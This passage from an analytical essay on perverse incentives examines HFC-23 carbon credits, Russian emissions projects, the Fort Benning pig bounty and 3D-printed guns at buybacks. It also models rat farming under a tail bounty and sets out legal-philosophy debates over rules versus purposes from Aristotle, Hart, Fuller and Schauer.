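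Calel (2011), in a comment also called *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, accepted Schneider's evidence but doubted that tighter caps would solve the problem. He modelled the scheme as a game in which a developer decides whether to start a polluting project that would be unprofitable without credits, and the executive board then decides whether to grant them. Once the plant is running, it destroys the gas if the board grants credits and vents it if the board refuses. Granting them is then better for the climate, even when the board knows that the plant exists only for the credits. The developer can foresee this and builds the plant, so a threat to withhold credits does not deter it.

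The board was tougher than Calel's model implies. It suspended the HFC-23 rule in 2010 (Carbon Market Watch, 2011). In November 2011 it revised the allowable waste ratio, according to a report by the Environmental Investigation Agency (EIA), a campaign group. UNFCCC's *Approaches for AM0001* lists 1.0 per cent as one option, slightly below the ratio Changshu had achieved without credits. The European Union went further and banned HFC-23 credits from its carbon market. Calel's model leaves out the buyers, who could refuse to pay without having to decide what happened to the gas.

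China has since replaced payment for destroying HFC-23 with a requirement to destroy it. IGSD (2024), a policy institute, describes rules under which plants must destroy the gas as far as practicable and pause production when their destruction and storage equipment is out of action. Extra waste now costs a plant money, which removes the old incentive to make more of it but also the reason to report carefully. According to the latest scientific assessment from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP), countries reported destroying or otherwise abating 23,000 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, yet measured emissions exceeded what the reports implied by 11,000 to 12,500 tonnes. The gap had been as high as 15,000 tonnes. Some of it may come from unidentified sources, so it does not prove that plants are breaking the rules, but reports and measurements agreed better when the gas earned credits.

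### The Russian plants that dropped the caps

If caps held the incentive in check, removing them should have made the problem worse. Two chemical sites in Russia, at Kirovo-Chepetsk and Perm, were close to a test of this. Each made both HCFC-22 and sulphur hexafluoride (SF6), a gas used to insulate electrical equipment. Making SF6 also releases some of it as waste. Both sites earned credits under Joint Implementation, the Kyoto Protocol's counterpart to the CDM for industrialised countries.

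Schneider and Anja Kollmuss published an analysis of these sites in 2015. *Has JI reduced GHG emissions?* (2015), a Stockholm Environment Institute paper from the same research project, gives a fuller account. Two of the three Russian projects began with the CDM's caps. In June 2011, while the HFC-23 scandal was in the news, they switched to monitoring plans without caps, retroactive to January 2010. From the second quarter of 2011, both projects reported an abrupt rise in waste HFC-23 and SF6, to levels unprecedented at both sites.

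Most of the jump came from a higher waste ratio rather than higher production, so higher sales do not explain it. Schneider and Kollmuss estimated that the Russian plants received 28 to 33 million credits too many, or 66 to 79 per cent of all the credits issued to them for periods without caps. It is hard to say how much the plants earned from the excess, because the price of such credits fell from more than €10 each in mid-2011 to less than €1 by 2015.

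The timing is strong evidence that the rule affected how much waste the projects reported. It is less certain that all the reported gas existed. In some periods the projects recorded burning more HFC-23 than they had generated, or recorded negative leaks, which is impossible. According to the original project documents, the sites had already been destroying part of their HFC-23 before the credits began. In the 2011 versions, the projects called this inaccurate and reported that they had destroyed none. A different auditing firm confirmed each account.

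The SF6 figures from Perm are especially doubtful evidence of overproduction. Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases* reports that waste SF6 ran at 16.9 per cent of useful SF6 between 2008 and 2010, compared with 2 per cent before the plant could earn credits. But the developers drew up the project only in 2011 and 2012, and then claimed credits back to January 2008. Managers could have made extra gas in 2008 in the hope of later credits, but it would have been much easier to write down a larger number afterwards. The claimed reductions from the two SF6 projects totalled 93 to 199 tonnes a year, although Russia's national inventory showed no more than 53 tonnes of SF6 emissions in any year from 2000 to 2007. The inventory has faults, but the discrepancy fits false reporting at least as well as real overproduction.

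The Daily Star's *Carbon credits like 'printing money'* quotes Kollmuss as saying that researchers could not prove fraud and could only point to the facts, though she interpreted those facts as a real increase in production. The operating companies did not respond to questions from *Nature*. Overproducing the gas would have been gaming under the new plans, and reporting gas that was never produced would have been fraud, but the excess credits did the same damage to the climate in either case.

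### The pig bounty at Fort Benning

Fort Benning, an Army training base in Georgia, had a growing problem with wild pigs, which dug up rare plants and got in the way of military exercises. In June 2007 the base announced a bounty to eradicate them. Hunters handed in a tail for each pig they killed, along with a form giving its sex, rough weight and location. The base first paid $25 a tail, then raised the reward to $40 in January 2008 after hunters complained about the price of fuel. Many retellings give only the $40 figure.

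Auburn University researchers were already counting the base's pigs with automatic cameras for another project. *Effectiveness of a Bounty Program for Reducing Wild Pig Densities* (Ditchkoff, Holtfreter and Williams, 2017) used those counts to evaluate the bounty up to February 2008. By then hunters had turned in 1,138 tails, and the base had spent $57,296, of which $35,950 went on rewards and the rest on traps and bait. The programme ran for three years and paid out about $125,000, according to the podcast Freakonomics, which sent a reporter to the base.

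The cameras covered two study areas and showed no decline in pigs in either. In the south, the density of pigs more than doubled in about six months, from 1.52 to 3.52 per square kilometre. In the north, it rose from 1.58 to 1.95, but the margins of error overlap, so that increase could be due to chance. Family groups grew in both places, and the number of young per adult female roughly tripled.

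Several people gave reasons to suspect that hunters cheated. Robert Holtfreter, who ran the pig research, doubted many of the forms. He told Freakonomics about one supposed kill of 30 pigs on a bare sandy hill where the Army drove tanks. A local meat processor said callers had asked him for tails from his carcasses or from domestic hogs. A taxidermist said a friend's pig farm had received similar requests, and pointed out that a piglet cost $5 or $10. Of the two staff members who handled the tails, one said he had no record of any cheating and the other declined to comment.

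If the base paid every tail at the rate then in force, the $35,950 it paid for 1,138 tails covered 638 tails at $25 and 500 at $40. Hunters would then have brought in 500 tails in the first two months of 2008, after only 638 in the whole second half of 2007. The higher reward might well have led more people to buy tails. It might equally have led honest hunters to stay out longer, and reported kills in the southern study area also sped up in January. Nobody measured how many tails came from elsewhere.

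Turning in purchased tails for the reward would be fraud, because it meant inventing a kill on the form. Such fraud would help explain how the base could pay for so many dead pigs and still have more live ones. It could not have caused the increase, though, since cutting the tail off a farm pig does not add to the number of wild pigs. Ditchkoff and colleagues looked to food to explain the increase.

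The region was emerging from a severe drought, and the autumn of 2007 brought an unusually large acorn crop. The base added to the pigs' food by supplying corn and canteen leftovers as bait, and hunters spread 40 tons of corn and 30 tons of slops to lure the pigs into the open. Holtfreter described hunters shooting three or four pigs from a group of fifteen or twenty, while the survivors ate well and learned to recognise the sound of tyres on gravel.

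Bait may explain much of the difference between the two study areas, but the comparison doesn't show how much. The base allowed baiting in the south and banned it in the north. The south was also mostly lowland hardwood forest and the north mostly pine, so the southern pigs probably had far more acorns too. In addition, the southern population had been unusually low in 2007, at little more than half its density of the year before, which left it room to recover.

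It shows even less about the bounty itself, because the base paid for tails from both areas, which left no area without a reward for comparison. Before the bounty, hunters killed an average of 939 pigs a year without payment. The researchers judged that the number killed under the bounty was similar, and too low to reduce the population. Much of the money may therefore have paid for pigs that hunters would have shot anyway. Hunters also had no reason to target the pigs whose removal would most slow breeding. In the south, 45 per cent of their kills were adult males, whose removal has little effect on it.

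### Guns printed for the buyback

In a gun buyback, officials try to get dangerous weapons out of circulation by paying people to hand in firearms, usually without asking where they came from. Anyone with a 3D printer can now make gun parts at home, and a payment that is generous for an old revolver may be far more than a plastic part is worth.

The best-documented case is a gun buyback held in Utica, New York, on 27 August 2022 by the state attorney general's office and the city police. An Associated Press report carried by The Independent describes a man from West Virginia who brought 60 3D-printed auto sears, small parts that convert a gun to fully automatic fire. The organisers treated each one as a "ghost gun", a firearm without a serial number, and paid $350 apiece, including a $100 premium for ghost guns. He received $21,000 in gift cards.

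The man, who used a pseudonym, gave a slightly different account on local television. TheBlaze's *Man says he was paid $21,000 for trading in 3D-printed guns* quotes him as saying he had printed frames and lower receivers, the main bodies of guns, on a $200 printer he got for Christmas. The payment for a single item would have covered the printer's price. The accounts agree on the sum he received and on how he made the parts.

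He met the organisers' conditions, so this was gaming, and he was open about it. *Seller exploits gun-buyback loophole with help of 3D printer* (Brooklyn Eagle, 2022) reports that he wanted to show that buybacks are futile when weapons can be printed. Because he set out to prove a point, his case is strong evidence that the loophole existed but tells us little about how often ordinary participants use it. His parts may also have distorted the official results. The attorney general's office reported collecting 296 guns at the event, including 177 ghost guns. If that total included his 60 parts, he accounted for about a third of the ghost guns.

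The office changed its rules within weeks. At its next buyback, in Camillus on 17 September, printed and homemade guns did not qualify, according to The Washington Times (2022). The newspaper also mentions a requirement that printed guns be able to fire several rounds safely, which would have been unnecessary if all printed guns were banned. Houston also stopped accepting printed guns at its second buyback, in October 2022, after a man received $3,000 for them at its first that July.

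### Which cases are strict cobra effects?

The table ranks the cases by how confident we can be that the reward caused someone to make more of what it was meant to remove.

| Case | Best evidence | Main doubt | Strict cobra effect? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Utica buyback | The seller's own account and the state's payment | Only one participant, who wanted to make a point | Yes, but tiny |
| Russian HFC-23 and SF6 | Reported waste jumped when the caps went | Some of the gas may have existed only on paper | Probably |
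| CDM plants | Two plants made less waste when it earned nothing | Few periods without credits to compare | Yes at those two, probably at others |
| Fort Benning | Pig numbers rose during the bounty | Bait, acorns and the end of the drought | No |

Houston seems to belong near Utica, but too few details are available to place it with confidence. The Russian plants rank above the CDM plants because the change there was much larger and came just as the rule changed, though someone who puts more weight on clean records could reasonably reverse the order. The total amount of extra gas is at best an estimate for both groups.

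Fort Benning comes last even though it is the only one of these cases where researchers saw the nuisance itself increase. Nobody has shown that anyone bred pigs for the bounty, and the extra pigs had plenty to eat without it. In the cases that do qualify as cobra effects, the things made for the reward did little direct harm, because the man in Utica gave his parts to the police and the chemical plants burned most of their extra gas. The harm came from the rewards, which lost New York $21,000 and gave the buyers of carbon credits permission to pollute.

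## When does producing the rewarded thing pay better than removing it?

Accounts of Hanoi describe rat farms, but nobody has documented a cobra farm in British India. Costs may explain the difference. As catchers reduce a wild population, each remaining animal takes longer to find, but raising one in a cage costs the same however many are left in the wild. A simple model shows when rearing pays better than catching and how that affects the wild population.

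### A model of hunting and rearing

Suppose a city pays *p* for each rat's tail. Catching a wild rat costs *h(N)*, where *N* is the number of wild rats, and rearing a rat costs *c*. Both costs are mainly time, valued at what the worker could earn in an ordinary job. Catching a rat costs more as *N* falls, a standard assumption that appears in Hassall & Associates' *Economic Evaluation of the Role of Bounties in Vertebrate Pest Management* (1998), a consultants' report for an Australian government bureau, and in the US Invasive Species Advisory Committee's *Harvest Incentives* (2014).

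For illustration, let *h(N)* = 100/*N* cents, where *N* is the number of rats in thousands, *c* = 0.5 cent and *p* = 1 cent. The city starts with 400,000 rats, so catching one costs 100/400 = 0.25 cent.

If nobody can rear rats, people hunt for as long as a tail earns more than it costs to get. The cost reaches the 1-cent bounty when 100/*N* = 1, where *N* is the number of rats in thousands, so hunting stops at 100,000 rats.

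Now suppose that people can also rear rats, that each worker can do only one job at a time, and that there are no spare workers. Everyone hunts at first, because catching a rat costs 0.25 cent and rearing one costs 0.5 cent. The cost of catching rises to 0.5 cent when 200,000 wild rats remain, and below that number rearing is cheaper. Workers therefore switch to rearing once *h(N)* exceeds *c*, provided that *p* also exceeds *c*, since otherwise rearing would lose money. The bounty now leaves 200,000 wild rats alive instead of 100,000. If the wild rats breed, some workers return to hunting whenever the number rises above 200,000, so both jobs continue.

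Raising the reward to 4 cents does not help. If no one could rear rats, the higher reward would have kept people hunting until only 25,000 rats were left. But it raises the value of a farmed tail as much as that of a wild one, so workers still switch from hunting to rearing when 200,000 rats are left. The city could have reached almost the same number by paying just under half a cent, which would have kept hunters at work without making any farm profitable.

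This result depends on the shortage of workers. If a family can tend its cages in the evening and hunt during the day, or if the farms need few workers and plenty of other people want work, nobody gives up hunting to farm. People then hunt as long as it pays better than an ordinary job.

| Wild rats left when hunting stops (illustrative) | Reward of 1 cent | Reward of 4 cents |
| --- | --- | --- |
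| No rearing | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Rearing, with workers scarce | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Rearing, with workers plentiful | 100,000 | 25,000 |

When labour is plentiful, farms cost the city money but do not protect the wild rats, at least until the money runs out. Most real places are probably in between. The Invasive Species Advisory Committee recommends that managers plan for the rising cost of capture by raising the bounty or adding other methods of control. In the model, a higher bounty works only if rearing is expensive or labour is plentiful, while poison or fencing can work regardless.

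Nebraska may have had both wolf farms and an empty bounty budget. History Nebraska, the state historical society, reprints a *New York Times* report from January 1902, when the state and its counties together paid $4 per wolf or coyote scalp. The State Auditor had investigated the large number of claims and concluded that farmers in the west were breeding the animals, which he said paid better than raising hogs. Hogs are a sensible comparison because the cost of rearing a wolf includes what the farmer could have earned from other work. In 1899 the legislature had set aside $60,000 for bounties. Old claims took $43,000 of it immediately, and the rest was gone within six months. Honest hunters also had to wait for their money, which made the reward worth less to them.

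The evidence for the farms is weak. The magazine Nebraskaland calls the wolf-raising a rumour and places it in a political fight over taxes, since many people in the east of the state saw wolves as a western problem. One farmer supposedly raised more than 100 wolves in a summer from "several" he had trapped. Even if he had trapped six pregnant females, each would have had to raise about 17 pups, far more than a normal litter. The report also inferred from the claims that wolves were increasing, but the claims counted only scalps.

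### What it costs to raise a rat or a cobra

Saigoneer reports that a pair of rats produces 35 to 70 young a year. At one cent a tail, a pair would earn a Hanoi farmer roughly 35 to 70 cents a year if all the young survived, so farming paid only if feeding and housing the rats cost less than that. Nobody seems to have recorded the cost, but rats will eat scraps. Because the reward was for tails, a farmer could also offset some of the cost by selling the tails of his breeding rats and still breed from them.

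Supplying tails in bulk would have been harder. Selling 1,000 a day all year would have taken 5,200 to 10,400 breeding pairs, even if none of the young died.

Joseph Fayrer argued that snakes grow too slowly for breeding to pay. This is a claim about *c*, and it is convincing at the Madras rate of one anna. In Bengal, two annas was about a day's pay. If wages in Madras were similar, then to make a profit a breeder had to feed and house a cobra until it was grown, and avoid being bitten, for less than half a day's pay.

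The point is weaker in other provinces. Fayrer's 1878 list of rewards, which the Friends of Snakes Society reproduces, gives one rupee (16 annas) a snake in the Central Provinces and two rupees in the North-West Provinces. At the Bengal wage, two rupees was 16 days' pay. If anyone bred snakes for profit, those provinces would be a good place to look. Yet the rumours the Society found concern Madras, Bengal and Bombay, where none of the rewards it lists exceeds four annas. People evidently suspected breeding whether or not it would have been profitable.

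The time to maturity also matters less if the government pays for young snakes. The naturalist H. M. Phipson described egg collectors, who did not have to wait for the snakes to grow up. Their cost per snake was probably very low, but they could claim rewards only for hatchlings from the eggs they found. They would have needed cobras that bred in captivity to expand as a rat farmer could, and Phipson had never heard of any.

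Wild cobras were also easy to find. In an 1879 newspaper that the Society cites, an official who had supervised the rewards in Bangalore estimated that there were about 1,000 per square mile. That may be an exaggeration, but catchers in Madras brought in hundreds of thousands of snakes in one month. When catching is that easy, *h(N)* stays below *c* and catchers have no reason to switch to breeding. By contrast, Hanoi's rats were cheap to raise, and catching them could mean wading through a sewer.

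### Why cut off a rat's tail and let it go?

A person who releases a tailless rat can never sell that rat again. They can earn more money only from its young, which anyone may catch. The economist Harold Demsetz described the general problem in *Toward a Theory of Property Rights* (1967). When hunters cannot control hunting by others, nobody gains by investing in the stock of game.

Suppose releasing one rat eventually lets people catch 20 more, each worth half a cent after the cost of catching it. The catchers as a group gain 10 cents. But if there are 500 of them, all equally likely to catch the young, the person who released the rat can expect only 10/500 = 0.02 cent. If killing a rat and disposing of its body takes effort worth 0.05 cent, saving that effort is a stronger motive for releasing it than the expected income from its young. Breeding becomes the stronger motive only when there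 are fewer than 200 catchers.

A wish to save effort would fit the city's switch from corpses to tails, since catchers then had to dispose of the bodies themselves. But cutting the tail off a struggling rat is probably harder, and more likely to get someone bitten, than killing it first. Vann gives breeding as the motive, which would make sense for a few people who had a courtyard or a stretch of drain to themselves but seems a weak reason for most catchers in a large city.

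Controlling land can be enough to make sparing its animals worthwhile. Demsetz's main example is the Indigenous hunters of the Labrador Peninsula, who developed private hunting territories as the fur trade developed. Some families hunted a different quarter of their land each year and left a tract in the centre as a reserve. This was practical because forest animals stay within fairly small areas and the families retaliated against trespassers.

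In at least some cases, American bounty hunters also secretly maintained breeding populations of wolves and other targeted predators, according to *Property in Wolves* (Whiteley, 2023), a legal history of bounties in the United States. That probably made extermination more expensive, but after three centuries of bounties and, at times, full-time government hunters, wolves were almost extinct in the country.

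A farmer keeps more of the return than a catcher with a hunting territory, because a cage stops the young from escaping and other catchers from taking them. The farmer receives the whole return on a breeding rat instead of one five-hundredth of it, so a farm can be profitable where releasing rats would not be.

In the model, cutting off rats' tails and releasing the rats leads workers to start farming, just as killing the rats does. Suppose no rats are born and catchers have cut the tails off 200,000 of the city's 400,000 rats. Catching a rat still costs 0.25 cent, but only half of those caught have a tail, so each tail costs 0.5 cent. Workers then switch to farming, as they would if the 200,000 tailless rats had been killed, but all 400,000 rats are still alive.

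### What published models assume

Most published work on bounties either leaves rearing animals for the reward out of the mathematics or treats it as a limit on the reward. *The Role of Bounties and Human Behavior on Louisiana Nutria Harvests* (Dedah, Kazmierczak and Keithly, 2010) leaves it out of its statistical model. Nutria are large semi-aquatic rodents that eat the roots of marsh plants, and Louisiana has paid trappers for their tails since 2002. The paper uses 45 years of data to estimate how the catch responds to the price per animal, allowing for unemployment, cold winters and alligators.

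In the model, anyone can trap. As the price rises, the catch grows at first, but eventually trappers take so many animals that too few remain to breed, and the yearly catch falls. With the model's coefficients, the catch peaks at about 1.27 million animals a year, at a price of about $14.40 each in 2000 dollars. Louisiana was paying far less. The model predicted a catch of 288,000 at a bounty of $4 and 392,000 at $5, close to the state's goal of 400,000.

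An owner with sole control of the animals would never trap past that peak, because that would reduce later catches. This restraint is desirable in a fishery, but the designer of a pest reward wants trappers to deplete the stock, so open access helps. Dedah and colleagues also fitted a version based on private ownership and got broadly similar results, so their data do not show which assumption suits Louisiana better. Neither version allows trappers to raise nutria. If trappers could raise them for less than the reward, the number of tails could keep growing at prices where the wild catch was already falling.

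Hassall & Associates built a spreadsheet that projects a pest population over twenty years. The user sets the share of animals removed each year, so the reward affects neither hunting nor farming in the model. They mention farming only in their discussion, where they argue that a low bounty brings no extra hunting, that a high one encourages fraud and farming, and that there "does not appear to be a happy medium."

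That is true in the rat example only for ambitious targets. To get down to 250,000 rats, the city must pay at least 100/250 = 0.4 cent, and any reward between 0.4 and 0.5 cent will work without making farms profitable. To get down to 150,000, it must pay 0.67 cent, which is more than the cost of rearing. A reward can meet the target without making farms profitable whenever catching the last animal the designer wants removed costs less than rearing one.

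Hassall & Associates' evidence comes from a bounty on dingoes, Australia's wild dogs. South Australia paid for 2,865 scalps in 1969, when it raised the reward from $2 to $6, and for 19,382 in 1970. In 1971 it cut the reward to $4 and received fewer than 2,000. The jump shows that people responded to the money, but the fall is harder to explain, because $4 brought in fewer scalps than $2 had. It could have happened without anyone farming dingoes, since hunters may have killed most of the dingoes within easy reach, used up a store of old scalps, or held new ones back in the hope of a better price.

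They point out that a landholder won't encourage pests for a $4 bounty if each animal does $10 of damage to his property, but someone who suffers less than $4 of damage from each might. The cost of rearing should therefore include the harm an animal does to the person who keeps it.

In *Incentive-Based Invasive Species Control* (Anderson and Kim, 2026), a study of Florida's programme to remove Burmese pythons, the risk of a "cobra effect" limits how much the state can pay per snake. Florida therefore also pays its hunters for their time. Outdoor Life reports rates of $18 to $30 an hour, plus $50 for a python up to four feet long and $25 for each further foot. An hourly wage lowers the cost of hunting but not of breeding, as long as the state can tell whether people are really searching. If Hanoi had covered half the cost of catching each rat in this way, hunters in the rat example would have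 paid only 50/*N* cents per rat themselves and switched to rearing when the population fell to 100,000 rats instead of 200,000.

Anderson and Kim found that a 10 per cent rise in hourly pay produced about 20 per cent more search effort, mostly because each hunter searched more. This supports the argument about hunting, but it does not measure how much breeding a higher payment per snake would have caused.

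All these models take the available methods as given. Lucas and Fuller (2018), in *Bounties, Grants, and Market-Making Entrepreneurship*, object that ordinary price theory explains why a subsidy increases output but not how a market starts for something previously untraded, since someone first has to discover a way to supply it. Their account is verbal and gives no costs, but it identifies a weakness in the rat example, which assumes that everybody knows from the first day how to run a rat farm. In practice, farms would probably appear some time after they became profitable.

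### What happens to the animals when the reward ends?

When a city stops paying for rat tails, captive rats lose their value but still need food, so their owner can either kill them or let them go. Releasing hundreds of rats is usually less work than killing and disposing of them, and most of the harm falls on other people. An owner who considers only his own interests will release them if killing them would be worse for him, counting his share of the harm and the risk of a penalty. A cobra breeder would have had more reason than a rat farmer to kill his animals, because cobras released near his house could bite him, unless he was willing to release them farther away.

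*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), which tells the Delhi story as fact, concludes from it that designers can be forced to choose between continuing a failing system and risking making things worse. The choice is less stark if the designer announces a closing date, because owners will kill their captive animals to collect the reward before it ends. The notice must be too short for farmers to raise another generation. The final payment can also be much smaller than the original reward, since it only has to make killing the animals more attractive than releasing them. The Invasive Species Advisory Committee recommends that managers develop an exit strategy and discourage releases through active enforcement.

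Even a mass release does not necessarily leave more animals than there were before the bounty. In the rat example, hunting cut the population from 400,000 to 200,000, so the farms would have to release more than 200,000 rats to leave the city worse off. A smaller release would undo only part of the reduction.

The wild population will also recover without any release once people stop hunting. If the city has food and shelter for about 400,000 rats, their number will tend to return to that level, and a release only speeds this up. Captive animals can do more lasting damage when they escape into a place where their species did not already live. Nutria came to Louisiana in 1938 for fur farming, and soon a small number escaped or were released into the marshes, where they had few predators. For much of the 1960s and 1970s, trappers took one to two million a year. Fur prices then fell, the catch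 dropped below 30,000 by the turn of the century, and the wild nutria multiplied. A 2001 survey estimated that they had damaged more than 83,000 acres of coastal wetland.

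## What is lost when a purpose is written down as a rule?

The model of hunting and rearing takes the offer of one cent per tail as given. Hanoi's officials arrived at that offer in three steps, each time replacing what they wanted with something easier to pay for. They wanted fewer people to die of plague, so they aimed for fewer rats, then paid for dead rats, and finally paid only for tails.

Each replacement was reasonable as long as certain other things were true.

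| What the officials wanted | What they put in its place | Why it made sense | What people could do instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fewer plague deaths | Fewer rats | Hanoi's rats were spreading plague, or soon would | Nothing known, since nobody earned money at this step |
| Fewer rats | Dead rats | The rat was wild | Farm rats |
| | | The rat lived in the city | Smuggle rats in from the rest of Tonkin |
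| | | The rat would otherwise have gone on living there | Hand in rats that were about to die anyway |
| Dead rats | Delivered tails | The rat had died | Cut off the tail and let the rat go |

Before the bounty, almost every dead rat in Hanoi was a wild one that had lived there, and almost every tail was still attached to a rat. Nobody had a reason to change this until the city offered the reward. As John and colleagues point out, people bred rats *because* the city was buying tails.

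Paying for tails explains only the tailless rats. If the city had gone back to paying for whole corpses, nobody could have sold a tail and released the rat, but farmers and smugglers could have delivered corpses just as easily. They had this opportunity because the city had earlier decided to pay for dead rats rather than for a smaller rat population. Nobody has documented residents of Hanoi handing in dying rats, and a catcher who did so might not have known it. The pig bounty at Fort Benning had a similar weakness, since it probably paid for many pigs that hunters would have shot anyway.

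All the conditions after the first row amount to requiring that the person claiming the bounty has reduced the number of rats living in Hanoi. A farmed rat would not have existed without the bounty, a smuggled one would have been outside the city, a dying one would soon have been gone, and a tailless one was still there. The city could have dealt with all four by promising each person a cent for every rat by which he or she reduced that number. That rule is short and close to what the officials wanted, but a clerk could not have applied it, because looking at a rat does not show how many there would have been without the person who brought it in.

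So the main loss in Hanoi came from *formalisation*, turning an intent into stated conditions that somebody can check, rather than from putting the purpose into words. Even a condition that nobody can check has some use. If the offer had covered only wild rats killed in Hanoi, the farmers would have had to commit fraud, which might have deterred some of them.

### Why the city could not pay for the goal itself

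John and colleagues think designers can rarely do without a proxy because of the limits of legibility, the limits of prediction and the need to choose.

A goal is *legible* if the designer can observe it well enough to act on it. Hanoi could not keep a running count of its rats, and even a perfect census would not have shown whom to pay. Paying everyone for a fall in the total creates what economists call the free-rider problem. Suppose 1,000 people catch rats, and the city splits one cent equally among them each time the total falls by one rat. A man who spends the night in the sewers and kills 50 rats adds 50 cents to the shared reward but gets only 0.05 cent of it. If he stays in bed while the others kill 50,000, he gets 50 cents. Everyone has the same reason to stay in bed. The city could make hunting worthwhile again by paying *each* person a full cent for each rat fewer, but it would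 then be paying 1,000 cents per rat.

A small crew with its own stretch of sewer might do better, since its members could see who was working. But rats move between sewers, so the crew's pay would still depend partly on its neighbours.

Paying for fewer plague deaths would have been even harder, because there is no record of who prevented a death, and the number of deaths also depended on how many infected rats arrived by ship and train.

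Prediction is limited because a designer would need to know every consequence of everything an agent could do to be sure that a proxy would never fail. John and colleagues compare this to having a "Laplacian demon", an imaginary being that can work out the whole future. They are right that no designer has one, but that does not excuse failures that could have been foreseen. The rat farms that followed the Hanoi bounty were foreseeable, since officials in Bombay had worried about snake farms 25 years before the bounty.

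A designer has to choose in order to be consistent. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C should not prefer C to A. John and colleagues infer that making consistent decisions requires ranking the options on a single scale, however much information goes into that scale. In Hanoi the scale was money. The city wanted dead rats, low costs and no carcasses at city hall, and any price list determines how much of one goal to give up for another, even if nobody has thought about it.

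This need forces the designer to decide how much the various aims are worth relative to one another, and the designer may never have had a view on that. It does not by itself make a proxy inaccurate, because a single scale can be quite subtle. The city, for example, could have paid two cents for a rat from the sewers and half a cent for one from the suburbs.

### Aristotle's correction

Long before anyone wrote about proxies, Aristotle observed in *The Nicomachean Ethics* that a law has to be general, and that sooner or later a case comes up that its wording handles badly. His remedy, which he called *equity*, is to say what the legislator "would have said had he been present" and would have put into the law if he had known. He thought the error lay "in the nature of the thing", rather than in the law or the legislator, because human affairs vary too much for any general statement to fit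 them all. Some matters therefore call for a decree that suits the particular facts. Aristotle compared such a decree to the soft lead ruler that builders used for a type of moulding named after Lesbos, which bent to follow the shape of the stone.

This adds to the story of the tails by explaining why careful drafting is not enough and by offering a test, which is easy to apply to the rat farms. If someone had asked the officials in April 1902 whether they would pay for rats bred to collect the reward, they would certainly have said no.

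It is much less clear who should apply the test. Aristotle has in mind a person who can look closely at one awkward case that arose by chance. In Hanoi, people produced awkward cases on purpose, to sell them. The comparison with the lead ruler also hides a drawback, which is that a ruler that bends to fit any stone cannot be used to show that a stone is crooked. Similarly, a clerk who is allowed to adjust the terms of a bounty can use that freedom to favor his relatives.

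(Aristotle also praises the person who takes less than his due even with the law on his side. Whether a rat catcher owed the city that kind of restraint is a separate question, which belongs to the ethics of exploiting a rule.)

### No vehicles in the park

The most famous modern discussion of the gap is in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, where the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958) imagined a rule that forbids people to take a vehicle into a park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart concluded that general words have a core of settled meaning surrounded by a "penumbra" of debatable cases, where the words do not determine the answer and someone has to decide.

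He also described a mistake that judges can make there. A judge picks out some features of a standard vehicle, such as travelling on land, carrying a person and moving under its own power, and treats them as always necessary and sufficient. He must then ban an electric toy car and let in bicycles, whatever the consequences. Hanoi's officials made a very similar mistake when they picked out one feature of an ordinary dead rat, that it has a tail someone can cut off, and treated the tail as sufficient.

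In *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of his 1961 book *The Concept of Law*, Hart argued that even ideal drafting would not remove the need for fresh decisions. One reason is that general terms have an *open texture*, so new cases can always make it uncertain whether they apply. He thought a deeper reason, beyond language, was that anyone who makes rules for the future is handicapped by "relative ignorance of fact" and "relative indeterminacy of aim". The people who banned vehicles from the park had decided that quiet mattered more than letting in cars and buses, but they had never considered whether it mattered more than the pleasure of a child with an electric toy car. When the child turns up, someone has to choose, and the choice makes the original aim more definite.

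Hart did not think this made rules hopeless. A rule against killing people works well because few circumstances change our view of a killing, and we can list the main exceptions, such as self-defence. Killing a rat in a city that feared plague must have looked equally simple, since it is hard to think of a wild rat the officials would have wanted to spare. But they overlooked that people could breed more rats to kill.

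The American legal scholar Lon Fuller thought that Hart had the easy cases wrong too. In *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, Fuller (1958) asked what Hart would say if some local patriots wanted to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it seems odd to say that the rule settles the matter. According to Fuller, ordinary cars are easy cases only because they are both noisy and dangerous, so we can exclude them without deciding whether the rule is meant to protect quiet or safety.

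Fuller's second example was a law that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. A policeman arrests a passenger who is sitting upright at three in the morning, gently snoring while he waits for a delayed train. He also arrests a man who has settled down with a blanket and pillow but has not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law, and clearly thought not.

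### Who was right about the park?

In *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, the legal philosopher Frederick Schauer (2008) finds Fuller's station example stronger than his truck example, because someone could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, whereas the snoring passenger is undeniably asleep. More importantly, he thinks the examples work against Fuller's own theory of meaning. The truck is a striking case only because it *is* a vehicle. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies, nobody would have thought the rule against vehicles was relevant. Words must therefore have some meaning that does not depend on the purpose of the particular rule.

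Gaming also requires a rule's literal meaning to differ from its purpose. If "a cent for each rat's tail" meant "a cent for whatever helps to rid the city of rats", a rat farmer could not have followed the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose.

A reply to Schauer in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, takes Fuller's side with the example of a baby stroller. The rule's plain meaning seems to cover strollers, yet nobody who reads it thinks they are banned, because their sense of its purpose excludes strollers from the ban before the question arises. This seems right about ordinary readers. But a visitor with a stroller and the park keeper both want the sensible reading, and neither gains from any other. Someone paid a cent per tail does gain from other readings, and will notice possibilities that a casual reader misses.

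Schauer also separates two problems that people tend to confuse. Sometimes an unexpected case makes a clear word unclear. The philosopher J. L. Austin's example was a goldfinch that meets every known test for being a goldfinch and then explodes, leaving us unsure what to call it. More often, the words are clear but following them gives a bad result. In *Riggs v. Palmer*, a New York case of 1889, Elmer Palmer had killed his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the grandfather's will. The majority and the dissent agreed that the statute, taken literally, gave him the property, but the majority refused to let him have it.

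Nearly all of Hanoi's difficulties were of the Palmer kind. Tails from farmed rats, or from distant provinces, were still rat tails. The only true borderline case may have been the "other rodents" that Vann mentioned to Franceschini, since someone at the counter would have had to decide which rodents counted as rats. Better definitions would have helped with those but not with the farms.

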